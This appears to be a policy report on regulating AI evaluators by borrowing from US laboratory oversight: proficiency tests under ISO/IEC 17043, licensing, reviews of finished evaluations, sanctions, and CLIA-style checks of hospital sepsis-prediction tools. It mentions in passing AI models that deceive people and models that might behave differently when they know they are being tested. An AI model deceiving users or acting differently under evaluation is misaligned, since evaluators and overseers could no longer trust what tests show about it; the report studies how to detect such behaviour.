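Kalkar and colleagues want to stop AI companies from choosing their own evaluators. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and a separate administrator would assign and pay the evaluators. They compare the current system to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. Laboratories can also choose their inspector, but federal pass marks limit the damage if they pick a lenient one, and AI evaluation has no equivalent.

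### The proposal to test evaluators

The closest borrowing from laboratories is a proposal that Kalkar and colleagues published in November 2026. Evaluators would take proficiency tests, including disguised ones where feasible. An accredited certification body would run the tests under ISO/IEC 17043, an international standard for the competence, impartiality and consistency of proficiency testing providers.

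The tests would assess individuals, as proficiency testing for Pap smears does. People could also earn a professional certificate, which they would have to renew periodically. The tests would show whether a person can design an evaluation and recognise when the evidence doesn't support a conclusion, but they might miss faults in an organisation, such as a manager changing a figure before the report goes out.

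Meeting ISO/IEC 17043 would help to keep the testing fair, but the provider would still need cases with defensible answers. It could easily write some, such as one that gives evaluators results from 20 tasks and has them judge whether the results support a claim that a model never deceives anyone. A case in which evaluators judge whether a live model is deceptive would need a reference model, and it is uncertain whether anyone can make good ones.

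Kalkar and colleagues add that being able to apply a method properly doesn't show that the method supports the conclusions people draw from it, which was the problem with PreOvar. They want separate institutions to study the methods themselves and share test materials. Evaluators would have to say when no reliable method exists for a question, and "insufficient evidence" would be an acceptable finding.

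Approval would cover only particular kinds of work, as a CLIA certificate does. An organisation approved to evaluate AI tutors would need separate approval to assess hacking abilities. The oversight body would also closely review some finished evaluations, including random cases, high-stakes cases and cases that had drawn credible complaints. These reviews follow the practice of financial audit regulators more than that of laboratory inspectors. An evaluator with serious or repeated faults would get no new assignments while the body reconsidered its approval.

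The table compares the two systems as of early December 2026.

| Part of the system | Laboratories | AI evaluators | Status for AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Federal certificate needed to test patients | Compulsory registration for some audits in California; federal licence in the FRONTIER Act | State registration enacted, starts 2029; federal licence proposed |
| Staff qualifications | Set by the complexity of the test | General competence required in Illinois; professional certificate suggested by Kalkar and colleagues | General rule enacted, for audits from 2028; certificate proposed |
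| Inspection | Every two years, except for the simplest tests | Reviews of selected evaluations | Proposed |
| Proficiency test | Usually three rounds a year for listed analytes | Tests of individual evaluators | Proposed by researchers; absent from the four schemes above |
| Check on the accreditor | Government re-inspects a sample of laboratories | One evaluation of Connecticut's whole pilot | One-off review enacted; regular re-inspection absent |
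| Sanctions | Fines, limits on testing, loss of certificate | Loss of approval or registration | Enacted in California and Connecticut, not yet in use |

The laws may take effect before the methods are ready, as happened with the Pap smear examination. Illinois's audits can begin on the same day California's criteria for approving evaluators are due. Kalkar and colleagues suggest approving evaluators based on what officials can check now, such as expertise and record-keeping, and adding requirements as researchers validate the methods.

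### CLIA for AI in hospitals

Jackson and colleagues, and separately Herman and colleagues, have proposed CLIA as a model for overseeing AI that hospitals use in patient care. In this version, the hospital corresponds to the laboratory and the AI tool to the laboratory's instrument. This is an easier case because the right answer can often be determined from patient outcomes.

Suppose a hospital uses a tool to predict which patients will develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) within two days. The hospital runs the tool on the records of 1,000 past patients, 50 of whom developed sepsis. The tool flags 90 patients, 40 of whom developed sepsis, so it catches 80% of the cases and 44% of its warnings are correct. A proficiency-testing provider could send the same records, with the names and outcomes removed, to many hospitals and grade their tools' predictions.

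The records are also real, so the provider doesn't have to plant anything in them. There is no obvious reason why a tool that only makes predictions would behave differently because it is being tested. The provider would have to use records that the developer had not used to train the tool, or the tool might already have learned the answers.

Outcomes are less reliable once doctors act on the predictions. If a warning leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, a correct warning will look like a false alarm. The hospital can reduce this problem by running the tool for a few months with its warnings hidden from staff, then comparing the warnings with what happened. Some diagnoses also depend on expert judgement, as with the breast biopsies on which pathologists disagreed. But for many predictions, such as whether a patient will die in hospital or return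 within 30 days, the hospital can wait and check the record.
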